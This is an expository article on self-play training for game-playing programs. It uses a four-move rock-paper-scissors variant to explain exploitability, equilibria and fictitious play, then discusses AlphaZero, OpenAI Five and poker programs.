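# Self-play and robust policies: why training against past versions of oneself does not find every way to beat an opponent

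## Self-play and what makes a policy robust

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself. The opponent in each training game is the program's current version or an earlier saved one, and the program shifts its play towards whatever wins. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers the method's use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies that surpass human expertise.

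Researchers who use self-play usually want a single program that no opponent can beat. Others try to collect every distinct way of beating an opponent in an archive. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), who work on such archives, note in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that self-play aims for the most robust solutions, not all the ways to beat a given opponent. Missing some winning strategies sometimes makes a program weaker, but not always. Some researchers expect self-play to find the missing strategies with enough training. Others think a learner needs opponents trained specially to expose its mistakes, and still others would rather map the winning strategies directly.

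### A game with four moves

A policy is a rule that chooses a move, or a probability for each move, in every situation that can arise in a game. For chess or Go, the rule is usually a neural network. For a one-move game, it is a short list of probabilities, which makes such a game useful for defining terms.

Take rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the Well, which French players add to the usual three. Rock and Scissors both fall into the Well and lose to it; Paper covers it and wins. A win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

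| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Well** | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same moves and the same payoffs. Symmetry lets one policy play both sides in self-play. In chess, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this only requires rearranging the input so that it always shows the board from the side of the player to move. The game is also non-transitive. Paper beats Well, Well beats Scissors and Scissors beat Paper, so nobody can rank the moves from best to worst.

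### Three questions about a player who always chooses Rock

A best response is a policy that scores as well as possible against one fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. If the opponent always plays Rock, for example, always playing Paper is a best response, and so is always playing Well. Each earns 1 per round. Mixing the two in any proportion also earns 1, but is never necessary. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that there is always a best response that doesn't use randomness, so trying each single move is enough to find out what a best response earns.

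Paper and Well are good answers only while the opponent keeps playing Rock. If the opponent switches to Scissors, Paper loses every round, and if the opponent switches to Paper, Well does. When nothing is known about the opponent, the thesis suggests assuming they will make the most damaging reply. In its chess example, one move wins a pawn whatever the reply, while another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. A player who assumes the worst chooses the move that wins a pawn.

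In the four-move game, the same reasoning leads to a mixture of Paper, Scissors and Well, each played with probability one third. Against an opponent who plays Paper, Paper draws, Scissors wins and Well loses, for an average of 0. Opponents who play Scissors or Well get the same average. Against Rock, Paper and Well win while Scissors loses, so the mixture earns (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average. No opponent can therefore do better than break even against the mixture.

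When both players use this mixture, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A pair of policies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, preparing for the worst opponent and looking for an equilibrium lead to the same policies, which follows from the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. With three players, or when the players' interests partly agree, the two approaches can lead to different policies, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee applies only to the average result, so a player using the mixture against someone who always plays Paper still loses about one round in three.

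One may also want a list of every way to beat the Rock player, which would contain Paper and Well. The list is useful even though it is not a strategy anyone can play. Suppose a tester finds that Paper beats the Rock player and looks no further. If the organisers then ban Paper, the tester will report that the problem has gone, but Well will still win every round. Anne and colleagues give a similar reason for their work. When an attacker faces a system that someone has to protect, knowing all the attacks can be critical both for judging how safe the system is now and for defending it.

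The same opponent gets three different answers: a mixture that earns 1/3, a single move that earns 1, and a list of two moves.

### Exploitability

The standard measure of robustness is exploitability. It is the amount a best response wins against a policy, beyond the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it in this way for a single policy. In a symmetric game the value must be 0, because whatever one seat could guarantee, the other could guarantee too. The formula then shortens to

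exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π)

where u(π′, π) is the average payoff to the policy π′ when it plays against π. Other works define exploitability for a pair of policies. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), for instance, takes the average of what each side could gain by switching. If both sides of a symmetric game use the same policy, the two definitions give the same number.

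A policy is robust when its exploitability is low, and an exploitability of zero means that no opponent beats it on average. Calculating exploitability for the four-move game takes four sums per policy, one for each move the opponent might play every time.

| Policy | Earns against Rock | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock alone | 0 | 1 | Paper or Well |
| Paper alone | 1 | 1 | Scissors |
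| Well alone | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| Paper 2/3, Well 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Paper or Scissors |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, 1/3 each | 0 | 1/3 | Well |
| All four moves, 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | Paper or Well |
| Paper, Scissors, Well, 1/3 each | 1/3 | 0 | Paper, Scissors or Well (all break even) |

The safest policy that still takes the full point from the Rock player every round plays Paper two thirds of the time and Well one third. A different opponent can beat this policy by an average of 1/3 of a point per round. Any policy that earns more against the Rock player than the robust mixture does must also risk losing to some other opponent.

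Poker players face the same choice. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, studied a weak learned policy for Leduc poker, a research game with a deck of six cards. A policy computed to be close to equilibrium beat it by 0.72 points a game. A best response would have won about 2.4, averaged over the two seats, so the safe policy won less than a third of what was available. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to exploit its opponent's weaknesses by reading their earlier hands. In Leduc it won roughly 1.0 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the standard unit of betting) from a set of deliberately flawed opponents, against roughly 0.5 for a comparable program trained by self-play alone. The danger is that the program may misread its opponent. As *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* points out, a best response to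 an estimate of someone's play inherits the errors in the estimate and has no guarantee of safety.

### The winning move that the robust policy never plays

The robust mixture gives Rock zero probability, even though Rock beats Scissors, because Well is at least as good as Rock against every opponent. Well scores the same as Rock against Paper and Scissors, and higher against Rock and Well. Game theorists say that Well weakly dominates Rock.

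Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, analyses the same game under other names, with Dynamite in place of the Well and Paper as the move that becomes obsolete. Removing the obsolete move leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with the new move in its place. Lohn cautions that a weakly dominated move may still be playable, since using it may do no harm. This leaves open whether the game with the Well has a second unbeatable policy that sometimes plays Rock.

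No equilibrium of this game includes Rock. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) proves that a game of this type, in which one of any two different moves beats the other, has exactly one equilibrium. It also proves that the equilibrium mixture cannot include a move it makes a profit against, which rules out Rock because the mixture makes a profit of 1/3 against it. Thananopavarn also proves that an equilibrium can use every move only if the number of moves is odd, so in this game, which has four, at least one must be left out.

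Suppose the robust mixture is changed to play Rock with probability ε, taken equally from the other three moves. An opponent who always plays Paper now wins whenever Rock comes up, while its wins and losses against the other three moves still cancel on average. The opponent therefore earns ε per round, and the exploitability of the new policy is exactly ε. Playing each move a quarter of the time gives the 1/4 in the table, so a policy that includes every way to win can be exploited, even though the robust mixture, which leaves out Rock, cannot.

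A move can also drop out of the best mixture without being dominated. Lohn solves larger games in which only one player has a strong new move, and some of the old moves drop out even though no other move is always at least as good. Each still beats some other move, but a player who includes them wins less often.

### Not using a strategy and not being able to meet it

A policy can therefore fail to find all the ways to win in two senses. It may never use some winning strategy, as the robust mixture never plays Rock, or it may have no adequate answer when an opponent uses that strategy. Only the second is a weakness, because exploitability depends on how much an opponent can win. An opponent gains nothing from the mixture's neglect of Rock, and one who plays Rock against it loses an average of 1/3 per round. But when a policy has no adequate answer to a strategy, an opponent can use that strategy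 to win on average for as long as the policy stays the same.

A player who learned the ordinary game might play Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each. Nobody can beat this policy in the ordinary game. But if the opponent can also use the Well and always plays it, the opponent wins two rounds in three and loses the third, a profit of 1/3 per round. This player, too, leaves out a winning move, but the losses come from playing two moves that lose to the Well.

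The player can partly repair this without ever playing Well. Lohn works out the case in which only one side has the new move, and that side comes out ahead by one game in nine, which corresponds to winning 55.6% of the time. In the four-move game, the best policy without Well plays Rock 3/9 of the time, Paper 4/9 and Scissors 2/9, and its exploitability is 1/9. Rock comes back because, without Well, it is the only move that beats Scissors. Leaving out a strategy can therefore be a weakness when, as with Well but not Rock, the omission leaves no full answer to something an opponent may do.

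In longer games, according to the thesis on imperfect-information games, a policy can be optimal for the whole game and still play badly in some positions. The bad play does no harm if the policy's own earlier moves keep those positions from arising. If an opponent can reach such a position only by giving up more than it then gains from the bad play, the policy still gets at least the value of the game. But if the opponent can get there by giving up less than it gains, the policy has a weakness, even if ordinary opponents rarely go that way.

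Finding such positions is hard because calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the entire game. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁴ decision points, which is barely feasible, and Go at about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers can instead freeze the policy and train an opponent against it. If that opponent wins, the policy has a weakness, but if it doesn't, a better opponent still might. Timbers and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the exploitability score in a game like chess. A strong program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

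The two failures are easy to tell apart in a four-move table, but harder in self-play, because the opponents are copies of the learner. If neither the current policy nor any saved version uses a strategy, the learner never faces it and gets no practice answering it.

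## Why self-play should lead to a policy that cannot be beaten

The case for self-play starts from the guarantee that no opponent can beat an equilibrium policy on average in a symmetric zero-sum game. This holds for every opponent, including unfamiliar ones and ones designed later to attack the policy, so nobody has to list the possible attacks in advance.

Self-play also seems to lead to an equilibrium. A learner that can find an improvement whenever one exists will stop changing only when no change helps, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, call an equilibrium a fixed point of self-play learning, and cite an earlier result that rational agents cannot converge on anything else. But this does not prove that the learner will ever stop changing.

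### Answering only the latest version

In the four-move game, a learner that trains each new version only to beat the last one never stops changing moves. If the first version plays Rock, the next can play Paper or Well. If it plays Paper, the next must play Scissors, which Rock and Well both beat. If the learner then picks Well, which is never worse than Rock, the next version must play Paper again, and the cycle of Paper, Scissors and Well repeats forever. Each version is a single move that some other move always beats, so the exploitability of the latest policy is always 1, even though beating the previous version in every round looks like steady progress. If the learner chooses differently when two moves would both win, the cycle changes but the exploitability is still 1.

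The basic reason for keeping past versions is that a mixture of them is harder to exploit than any single version. After the opening Rock and three laps of the circle, there are ten versions. A player who picks one at random each round plays Rock four times in ten and each of the other moves three times in ten. The exploitability of that mixture is 1/10, and it falls towards zero with more laps.

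However, this result is partly luck, because the circle visits Paper, Scissors and Well equally often and the robust mixture happens to do the same. Suppose the rules change so that Scissors scores 2 points for beating Paper, and Paper loses 2. The best responses don't change, so the learner goes round the same circle and its average still tends to one third each. But the robust mixture is now half Well, a quarter Paper and a quarter Scissors. Always playing Scissors against the learner's average earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point per round, however long training goes on. To fix this, the learner has to train against the average of its past versions, as well as use that average as its final policy.

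### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed a method of this kind in 1951, called fictitious play. Each round has three steps:

1. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each move so far.
2. The player treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy and finds a best response to it.
3. The player plays that response, which the opponent adds to its own count.

The output of fictitious play is the average of all the moves played, not the last move. Brown conjectured that these averages would solve any two-player zero-sum game. Robinson proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951), using an induction that removes one row or column of the payoff table at a time. In modern accounts, both players update at once, but Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version used a different order.

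Suppose both players in the four-move game open with Rock and break ties in favour of Paper, then Scissors, then Well. By symmetry they always choose the same move, and they repeat each move in longer and longer runs: one Rock, three Papers, five Scissors, seven Wells, nine Papers, and so on.

| Rounds played | Latest run | Rock, Paper, Scissors, Well so far | Exploitability of the latest move | Exploitability of the average |
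|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, 1 time | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper, 3 times | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Scissors, 5 times | 1, 3, 5, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 16 | Well, 7 times | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 25 | Paper, 9 times | 1, 12, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | Well, 19 times | 1, 27, 33, 39 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | Well, 199 times | 1, 3267, 3333, 3399 | 1 | 0.0067 |

The learner never plays Rock again after the first round, because Well weakly dominates Rock and does strictly better against the opening Rock. The learner drops Rock without anyone having to identify it as obsolete.

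The run lengths also explain how quickly exploitability falls. After k runs the players have played 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2k − 1) = k² rounds. The total that a best response would have won against the whole history grows by only about 2/3 per run, so after k runs it is about (2/3)k. Dividing this by k² gives an exploitability of about 2/(3√t) after t rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the same run lengths for ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

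Convergence can be much slower in other games. For a game with four moves a side, the classical bound based on Robinson's analysis guarantees only that the error shrinks like one over the sixth root of t, so a tenfold improvement could take a million times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks like one over the square root of t in every zero-sum game. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong form of this conjecture in 2014, but their example needed an adversary to break ties. Wang then built a game with ten moves a side in which no ties occur after the first round and the error shrinks only like one over the cube root of t.

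Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that there is no limit to how slow this can get. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves in which the error shrinks like one over the k-th root of t. They checked the proof in the Lean proof language. Their smallest game has four moves, one of which the players use only in the first round, like Rock above. In the game with 76 moves, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred million times as many rounds. Robinson's theorem still holds in all these games, but it gives no useful bound on the number of rounds needed.

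The slow games are artificial, and Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game ensure the square-root rate. The slowness also seems to come from players moving in whole steps. In its history of the method, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t in an idealised version where the players adjust continuously.

### From payoff tables to poker

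Fictitious play needs a payoff table with a row for every deterministic policy. In a game with many turns, each policy names an action for every position, so the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of positions. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) shows how to do the same calculation position by position, with work that grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

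The difficult part is averaging the policies, because each one has to be weighted by how likely its own earlier actions are to lead to the situation. Suppose a player wants an equal mixture of two poker policies. The first always reaches a certain situation and then bets. The second gets there one time in ten, because it usually folds earlier, and then checks. A player who tossed a coin before each hand and followed one policy throughout would be following the first policy in ten out of every eleven visits to that situation, and would bet 10/11 of the time. An unweighted average would bet only half the time. Heinrich and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted averaging in Leduc poker, over 400,000 rounds and five repetitions. The unweighted method gave noisy results, while the weighted one reliably got much closer to equilibrium.

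The second method, fictitious self-play, avoids visiting every position. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error, to find an approximate best response from sampled games. It also uses supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples, to estimate the average of the player's past behaviour. In a simplified version of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with about ten million states, this method reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds. The method that visits every position still had an exploitability above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

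The convergence theorem allows approximate best responses, but only if their error shrinks to zero as training goes on. The learner must also explore enough to find good responses. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of computing per round is enough to guarantee convergence. Every practical system has limited computing per round, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

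Heinrich and Silver then used two neural networks for each player. One learns a best response to the opponents' past behaviour, and the other imitates the player's own past best responses, so that it represents their average. In Leduc poker, the players acted from the average network 90% of the time and from the best-response network otherwise, and they came close to an equilibrium. Training converged when the average network's memory was a random sample of the player's whole history, but diverged when it held only the most recent part.

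Heinrich and Silver also trained players in ordinary self-play with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. Another network recorded the average of each player's behaviour, but they did not use this average in training. Neither the latest DQN policy nor the average approached equilibrium. Averaging afterwards also did not help in the game with the double-scoring Scissors, but Heinrich and Silver give a different explanation for their result. They think DQN's training games were too similar to one another and covered too few situations.

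In chess and Go, unlike in poker, both players see the whole position, which helps self-play. Heinrich and Silver note that playing the best response to only the latest version converges in finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind. Suppose each version computes the best action against the previous version in every position, including positions that neither side would normally reach. The first new version then plays every last move correctly. The next also plays the second-to-last moves correctly, because the replies to them are now right, and so on back to the opening. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order because the players choose at the same time. The argument requires a correct answer in every position, but a neural network gets most of its practice in positions that its own games reach.

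### What a pool of past versions rewards

Many self-play systems keep a pool of saved versions and train the learner against opponents drawn from it. If the pool contains policies π₁ to πₙ, and the learner meets each πᵢ in a share wᵢ of its games, the learner tries to maximise

J(π) = w₁u(π, π₁) + w₂u(π, π₂) + … + wₙu(π, πₙ)

This is its average result against the pool, and it has two consequences for what the learner will find.

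Suppose two policies both earn the highest possible score M against the pool. A learner that plays the first with probability p and the second otherwise earns pM + (1 − p)M = M, so learning a second way to beat the same opponents doesn't raise the score. Against a pool that contains only Rock, a learner that has found Paper gains nothing by also finding Well. This does no harm until Scissors joins the pool, when Well would help but the learner has never practised it.

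The objective also gives no weight to strategies outside the pool. If a strategy σ has a share of zero, its term is 0 × u(π, σ), so J is the same whether the learner always beats σ or always loses to it. For example, if the pool is half Rock and half Scissors, Well beats both and earns 1, while Rock earns 1/2, Paper 0 and Scissors −1/2. Well is the only best response and wins every training game, but it loses every game to Paper. Testing against the pool cannot reveal this weakness because Paper is not in it.

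Defenders of self-play can reasonably reply that training does not end there. The learner adds its new policy, Well, to the pool. With one copy each of Rock, Scissors and Well, Well still scores 2/3 on average and Paper only 1/3. Each further copy of Well favours Paper, which draws level at two copies and is ahead from the third. The learner then switches to Paper, which later makes Scissors attractive again, and fictitious play continues towards the robust mixture. On this view, self-play has just not found the missing strategies yet. Whenever the current policy has a weakness that the learner could exploit, copies of that policy build up in the pool until exploiting it is the best response to the pool.

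The reply depends on the learner being able to find Paper once Paper would improve its results. In the four-move game, it can try all four moves. In a large game, it changes its policy gradually and mostly tries small variations on what it already does. Suppose Paper stood for a plan of ten precise moves that wins only if the player makes all of them, and the learner tries each move one time in ten when it has the chance. It would complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts, and until then nothing in its results would show that the plan was worth learning. A plan that improves results a little when half-finished would be much easier to find.

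Large games may also break other assumptions of the proof. The learner may run out of training time before enough copies of the weak policy build up, or the pool may discard old versions to save space. A network may also get worse against old opponents while it learns to beat new ones. Self-play may still produce a robust policy in a particular game, but Robinson's theorem does not guarantee it, so someone has to test the trained network.

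### Making the latest policy converge

Fictitious play protects the average of all past versions, but a developer usually wants to use the latest network. Averaging the numbers inside many networks does not generally average their behaviour, and training a separate network to imitate the history adds work and error. Regularised self-play tries to make the latest policy itself converge. It adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy ρ, so the learner maximises

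u(π, opponent) − λD(π, ρ)

where D measures how much the two policies' move probabilities differ and λ sets the strength of the pull. Without the penalty, small improvements against the current opponent carry the policy round the equilibrium, much as the learner above went round from Paper to Scissors to Well. The penalty can turn this circle into an inward spiral.

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares three choices of reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent uses a fixed policy, such as one that plays all moves equally often. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, uses a snapshot of the learner and replaces it at regular intervals. Savcı's method, also called GARIP, uses a running average of the learner's past policies.

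A fixed reference biases the learned policy. In the four-move game, a reference that plays every move a quarter of the time keeps the probability of Rock above zero, while the only unbeatable policy never plays Rock. The developer has to weaken the pull towards the reference over time to remove the bias. A moving reference avoids this problem because it catches up with the learner once the learner settles, and the pull vanishes. In GARIP's version for payoff tables, each step first improves the policy and then moves it a fraction β of the way towards the running average, which multiplies the distance between them by 1 − β. Savcı proved that the latest policy converges if it starts near an equilibrium that uses every move, and conjectures that a small β works from any starting point. With a large β, the policy and its average sometimes both settled on a policy that an opponent could still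 exploit.

Savcı measured exploitability on random games with ten moves a side, as the sum of what both players could gain by switching strategies. After 5,000 steps, the latest GARIP policy scored 0.003, against 0.09 for R-NaD, 0.12 for the fixed reference and 2.5 for plain self-play. These results used default settings, and with tuning R-NaD did about as well as GARIP.

Savcı then trained neural networks on four board games. After training, each network stayed fixed while a new opponent learned to beat it. The table gives the share of games this opponent won, averaged over eight runs, so lower numbers mean a more robust policy.

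| Game | Running average (GARIP) | Snapshot (R-NaD) | Fixed reference | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Othello | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Hex | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

In Connect Four and Othello, a moving reference made the policy much harder to beat. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess played on a 3-by-4 board, plain self-play was the most robust, and it won 59% of its games against GARIP and 67% against R-NaD. Savcı attributes the difference to cycling. In Animal Shogi, the new opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell during training from 0.52 to 0.35 to 0.28, so there was no cycling for the reference to prevent, and the pull toward it only hindered the learner. In Connect Four and Othello, the win rate stayed high. Hex, on an 11-by-11 board, was too hard for any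 of the methods, which did not use search.

The explanation fits, but the evidence for it is thin. Plain self-play improved without help in only one game. A win rate that stays high for new opponents does not prove that the learner is going in circles, since a learner that is stuck gives the same result, as all the methods did in Hex. The new opponents had only 400 training updates, compared with 1,000 for the policies they faced in the three smaller games, so opponents trained for longer might win more often. The results do show that the convergence argument for chess-like games does not carry over to trained networks, because plain self-play was still easy to beat in Connect Four and Othello, where both players see the whole board.

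If a moving reference lags too far behind, it pulls the learner back towards outdated play. In a further test on the Coin Game, a simple two-player video game, Savcı found that 10 of 40 R-NaD runs ended in an easily exploited policy when the snapshot changed every 200 updates. None of the 40 GARIP runs at its usual setting did. R-NaD had no such failures when the snapshot changed every 100 updates, and over all the settings tried, the two methods failed about equally often.

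### What an equilibrium gives up against weak players

Even if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the equilibrium policy gives up winnings against weak opponents, as in the Leduc example earlier. Murgoci and colleagues also measured this loss in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. They tested an equilibrium policy against opponents with fixed flaws and calculated the most any policy could win from each. One opponent never bets and folds to every bet. A best response bets every time and wins 1 chip per hand, while the equilibrium policy wins 0.14. Another opponent, the "maniac", always bets with the lowest card. A best response wins 0.25 chips per hand from it, and the equilibrium policy wins nothing.

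In Leduc poker, the equilibrium policy won an average of 0.41 big blinds per hand from the eight flawed opponents that the program AlphaExploitem had trained against. AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much, and the most that any policy could win was about 1.53. Against twelve flawed opponents that AlphaExploitem had not trained against, it won 1.16 and the equilibrium policy won 0.53, out of a possible total of about 1.92. Much of AlphaExploitem's advantage came from remembering earlier hands. When the researchers hid those hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 against the familiar opponents and 0.52 against the new ones.

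AlphaExploitem also nearly broke even against the equilibrium policy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it had not lost its basic strength. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit mistakes. In the four-move game, for example, a player who always chooses Paper also breaks even against the robust mixture but loses every round to Scissors. The flawed Leduc opponents also followed fixed rules, so none could fake a weakness and then change its play once AlphaExploitem had adapted.

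## Self-play in chess, Go, Dota 2 and Stratego

The practical case for self-play rests on match results. Programs trained mostly or entirely against themselves have beaten world champions and the strongest older programs, although no convergence proof covers the large networks that play chess, Go or Dota 2. Their builders explain this success by saying that a learner that plays itself runs into its own mistakes and corrects them.

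### How self-play might correct its own errors

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, makes this claim most plainly in an interview, Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. AlphaGo suffered from what Silver calls delusions, persistent misjudgements of a position that led it into mistakes. He says the team tried many remedies and did best by trusting trial-and-error learning more. The team had collected 100 positions that AlphaGo misjudged in this way, and AlphaZero, a later program that learned only from self-play, judged all of them correctly. When the team trained AlphaZero again from new random weights, it fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

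Silver has also made a more general claim, which Doggers reports in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*. Silver holds that the only way to remove every error from a complex system is to let the system correct itself, and that the same process can take it from random play to the highest level.

Self-play would correct a network that gives a lost position a value of +0.8, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The program steers towards the position because it looks good, the other copy wins from there, and training lowers the estimate towards −1. Training also makes the winning moves more likely, so the next version exploits the mistake more reliably. Because the opponent improves along with the learner, it keeps getting better at exploiting mistakes.

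For self-play to correct a mistake, a player has to find the moves that punish it, but an opponent using the same network may overlook them too. In Go, if the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, one copy doesn't defend the group and the other doesn't attack it. The game then ends much as the network predicted, and nothing corrects the estimate. Random exploration or searching ahead can expose the mistake, but only if one of them tries the attack.

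The 100 positions are good evidence that self-play can fix errors researchers already know about. They are weaker evidence about unknown errors, because the team collected the positions before AlphaZero existed, and a new program may misjudge other positions. The regular order of the corrections suggests that learning is dependable, but if every run fixes the easy errors first, every run may also stop with the same hard errors unfixed.

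### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 learned first from human games and then by playing randomly chosen earlier versions of its network. Okun reported from the 2017 match in Wuzhen that the version that beat Ke Jie had learned entirely from games that earlier AlphaGo versions had played against themselves, because those were the best games available.

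*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares how AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero generated their self-play games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and the best player so far generated all the games. After each round of training, the new network played a match against that player and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test. It updated a single network continually and always used the latest version for both sides.

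So AlphaZero never practises against its past, the approach that led round in circles in the four-move game. AlphaGo Zero's test would not have prevented that either, since Paper beats Rock in every game and would pass easily. Games in which both players see the whole board are safer in theory, but Savcı's plain self-play networks were still easy to beat in two of them. One likely reason for AlphaZero's steadier progress is that it searches ahead during training, which Savcı's networks did not. Each move in a training game takes four steps:

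1. The network looks at the position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search plays out possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it hasn't tried much yet. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move.
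3. The program chooses its move according to the share of visits that each move received.
4. When the game is over, training moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the visit shares.

The last step minimises

(z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v the network's estimate, s(a) the share of visits that went to move a, and p(a) the network's probability for that move. The final term keeps the network's weights θ small.

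For example, the network might give a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move works and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60%. The next search starts from a better estimate and can look further ahead, which produces still better training examples.

Search also helps with shared blind spots, since it may find a strong reply to which the network assigns a low probability. But search mostly tries moves to which the network assigns a high probability, so it may rarely try a reply whose probability is near zero. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities to make the search explore more.

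Silver and colleagues tested the trained AlphaZero in three matches of 100 games, with one minute per move. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. At shogi, or Japanese chess, it beat the program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

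Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 100-game matches against Stockfish starting from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won every match convincingly. This tests breadth better than letting AlphaZero choose its own openings. But AlphaZero had discovered all twelve by itself and played them often in training, so the positions were familiar.

Doggers reports Silver's prediction that the same algorithm with more computing power would beat the old AlphaZero by 100 games to 0, that a later version would do the same to its predecessor, and so on for decades. AlphaGo Zero has already beaten the original AlphaGo 100–0. The predicted learning is impressive, but if Silver is right, each program in the series is about as exploitable as a program can be, because its successor would beat it in every game.

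Beating the previous version also does not prove progress, as the four-move game showed. The wins over Stockfish and Elmo are better evidence, because other people built those programs by other methods, and a learner that was only cycling through the same strategies would be unlikely to beat both decisively.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played a reduced version with 17 of the 117 characters, called heroes, and without a few items, which left its opponents fewer strategies to try.

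*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of self-play. The latest version played against itself in 80% of the training games and against older versions in the other 20%. The researchers included older versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which a learner forgets how to handle many kinds of opponent because it needs only a few tricks to beat its immediate predecessor.

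The training system chose older opponents by how hard they still were to beat. Each past version i has a score qᵢ, and the learner meets it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten iterations, the current version joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. When the learner loses to an old version, that version's score stays the same. When the learner wins, the score falls by

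0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of versions in the pool. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that the learner meets some versions more often than others. A rarely used version loses more points per defeat, so over many games its score depends on how often it loses and not on how often it plays.

For example, if the learner always beats version A and beats version B half the time in a pool of 100 versions, then after 20,000 games against the pool, A's score falls by about 2 and B's by about 1. The learner then meets B about e (2.7) times as often as A. When the learner improves quickly, old versions soon drop out of use, and when it improves slowly, it keeps meeting a wide range of them.

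Berner and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, except that they use the latest policy at the end instead of the average. The scheme protects against forgetting, but it can't introduce a strategy that no earlier version used.

OpenAI therefore added variety by hand. It randomly changed the heroes' strength, speed, gold and other properties at the start of training games. It also randomized the teams and, within limits, the items the heroes bought. Berner and colleagues considered varied training games necessary for coping with the range of strategies humans use.

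One of these changes dealt directly with plans that bring a reward only when complete. Dota rewards players for killing a powerful monster called Roshan. Early in training the heroes were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so that weak heroes sometimes won the fight and learned that it was worth trying. This worked because the developers already knew that Roshan was worth killing, and they could not have done the same for a strategy nobody had thought of.

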